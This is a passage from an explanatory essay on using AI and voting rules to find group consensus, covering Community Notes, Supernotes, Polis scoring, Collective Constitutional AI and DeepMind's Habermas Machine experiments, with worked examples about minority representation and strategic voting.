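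This score would reject bus timetable A. If people approve of any timetable that is better for them than the current one, A gets 0.5 and the other three tie at 1, even though villagers gain 1 minute under B and 8 under C. A bridging rule also requires many ratings from the same people to show who usually disagrees with whom, and HCMD-zero's single votes could not have provided that.

Since July 2025, X has run a pilot in which AI systems also write notes, while human raters and the algorithm still decide which ones appear. *Supernotes* (De and colleagues, 2025) tested a closely related idea. It reported that 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note never had a note displayed, because no note won enough support across viewpoints. Its system used a language model to write many new notes from the existing ones, and a model trained on millions of past ratings to pick the one that varied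 raters would probably find helpful. On 100 sample posts, people preferred the AI's notes to the best existing ones 75.2 percent of the time.

Like HCRM, this uses predicted votes during training and real people at the end. It also has the same weakness, since a note can appeal to both camps by leaving out a fact that one of them disputes. Community Notes can reject most proposals because a post without a note is acceptable. But a group with a fund has to divide it somehow, and if a bridging rule rejects every new proposal, the old division stays in force.

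Polis, an online consultation tool, lets people write short statements and vote to agree or disagree with each other's. It groups participants by their voting patterns and calculates a "group-aware consensus" for each statement:

$$\prod_g \frac{A_g + 1}{N_g + 2}$$

*A* is the number of people in group *g* who agreed and *N* is the number who voted. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme figure. Suppose 57 of 60 people in one group and 8 of 40 in another agree with a statement. The statement's score is 0.94 × 0.21, or 0.20. If 39 of the 60 and 26 of the 40 agree with a different statement, it also has 65 supporters, but it scores 0.41. Because the score multiplies the groups' figures, strong support in one group does little to make up for rejection in another.

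*Habermolt* (2026) describes Polis as a way to map a disagreement instead of condensing it into a single statement, but the map can still be used in training. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans use Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers turned statements with broad support across groups into written principles and trained a language model on them. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on a developer's principles, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. These results are encouraging, but they measure the chatbot's behaviour and can't show whether people who disagreed with the chosen statements were content with the result.

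Bridging creates an incentive to infiltrate the other side. Suppose all 60 members of the larger group and none of the 40 in the smaller group support a statement, but 10 of the 60 have voted with the smaller group on unrelated matters often enough that the software places them in it. The smaller group now appears to have 50 members, 10 of whom support the statement. The average of the two groups' approval rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while the Polis score rises about ninefold, from 0.02 to 0.21. The Polis formula also gives small groups a lot of power. If three people vote so unusually that they form their own group, a statement they all reject gets a quarter of the score it would have received if they had all supported it.

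### Drafting, criticising and revising

All of these rules can only choose among the proposals on the ballot. A villager who votes against A can't explain that a later last bus would have changed their mind. If people can give reasons before they vote, the AI may be able to draft something that both groups prefer.

DeepMind researchers first tried this in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker and colleagues, 2022). One language model wrote possible consensus statements on questions such as whether to tax sugary drinks, and another predicted how much each member of a group would agree with them. More than 70 percent of the time, people preferred the resulting statements to those of a language model that had only been given instructions. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree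 with the statement.

The 2022 system combined the predicted levels of agreement in several ways, from giving everyone equal weight to considering only the most dissatisfied person. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that combining levels this way assumes one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and may reward people who exaggerate theirs. The group therefore based its next system on rankings.

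That system is the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for work on how people reach agreement through reasoned discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, the process took about 15 minutes:

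1. Each person privately wrote an opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select a few.
4. The participants ranked the selected statements themselves, and the same voting rule chose a winner.
5. Each person wrote a criticism of the winner, the system produced revised statements in the same way, and the participants ranked those.

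Finally, the participants chose between the winning first draft and the winning revision. The researchers had trained the first model on statements that participants had rated highly, and the second on earlier participants' rankings. Tests with parts of the system removed showed that the simulated election contributed most to its success.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, chooses the option that beats every other in pairwise votes if one exists, and has a procedure for resolving cycles. Adding near-copies of a statement doesn't split its support, which matters when a language model writes the candidates. But on the bus timetables, this rule would choose A, so any protection the Habermas Machine gives minorities has to come from what it drafts and how it responds to criticism.

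Tessler and colleagues compared the AI with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The AI's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were amateurs, like the human referees who competed with HCRM. Nobody criticised or revised statements in this comparison.

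A separate panel of 155 people judged the AI's statements clearer and more informative. According to the study's summary, outside judges also rated them higher for perceived fairness, but the detailed results show no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The judges did think the AI's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

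The evidence for revision is stronger. In three more sets of groups, totaling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the first draft 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the system ignored them when writing some of the new statements. Participants preferred the statements that took their criticisms into account.

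Groups also became less divided. The larger side's lead over the smaller grew by about 8 percentage points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not increase among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. It did increase in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, which suggests that mediation itself matters more than having an AI run it.

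### What happened to minority opinions

Tessler and colleagues measured how far each statement leaned towards the majority's or the minority's side. The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average, and the first drafts gave its opinions a weight of 0.29. The weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms, which is good evidence that the system did not simply repeat the majority's view. But the measure covers only how far a statement leans to one side, and a statement could give the minority's position plenty of weight while leaving out the most important reason for it.

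Opinions moved the other way, with the majority growing in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. Whether that is a problem depends on why people moved. Some may have heard a good argument, while others may have given in after learning they were outnumbered. The researchers found no sign that groups shifted further when more of the statements they saw leaned towards the majority.

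The extra weight also gives people a reason to pose as dissenters. Someone who mildly supports a proposal could write a hostile criticism to pull the revision closer to their own view. Participants had little to gain from this because the statements didn't affect them, but residents deciding on a bus timetable would have more to gain.

The accuracy of the predicted rankings matters for fairness too. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, which would give those people a less accurate ballot in the simulated election. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

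### From groups of five to a whole town

In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the British population used the Habermas Machine in three weekly sessions. They endorsed its statements about as strongly as earlier participants had, and there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, and the system did not check facts, so people could have converged on a mistake.

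Several critics object to the system's aim. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it values agreement too highly and reduces citizens to writing and rating opinions in private. A language model even drafted the questions, which the researchers then vetted. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection by Volpe, that Habermas never proposed organising discussion around the goal of consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. This defence is reasonable for a statement of opinion but weaker for a bus timetable, which can give each bus only one departure time.

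Others question what the participants' approval means. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people may trust the system because they think it is objective, without understanding design choices such as the ranking method. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the relationships that discussion builds. Habermas Machine participants never spoke to each other, which spared them social pressure but gave them little chance to build trust.

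Some people may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A town that relied on such a system could lose the people most likely to object to its use. Research from outside DeepMind is starting to appear. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment in Finland in spring 2026, in which about 400 students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The experiment varied whether AI helped them learn about the subject and whether it helped combine their views. The abstract reports no results.

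Minorities may fare worse in larger groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions on a question, and every model represented the opinions of people who considered themselves a minority less well than other people's. Tessler, Evans and colleagues expect that an AI seeking approval from a very large group might produce short, bland statements.

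One proposal is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the tables' statements ten at a time. People could then check the result at every stage. The danger is that a minority spread thinly across the tables disappears at the first stage. If 30 percent of the 1,000 hold a view and sit at random, they will be a majority at only about 5 tables in 100. If each table's statement followed its majority, a view held by 300 people would enter the next stage as the view of about 5 tables. The Habermas Machine's first drafts gave minorities weight in proportion to their numbers in groups of five. Minorities would need the same proportional weight at all three stages for those 300 people to be heard.
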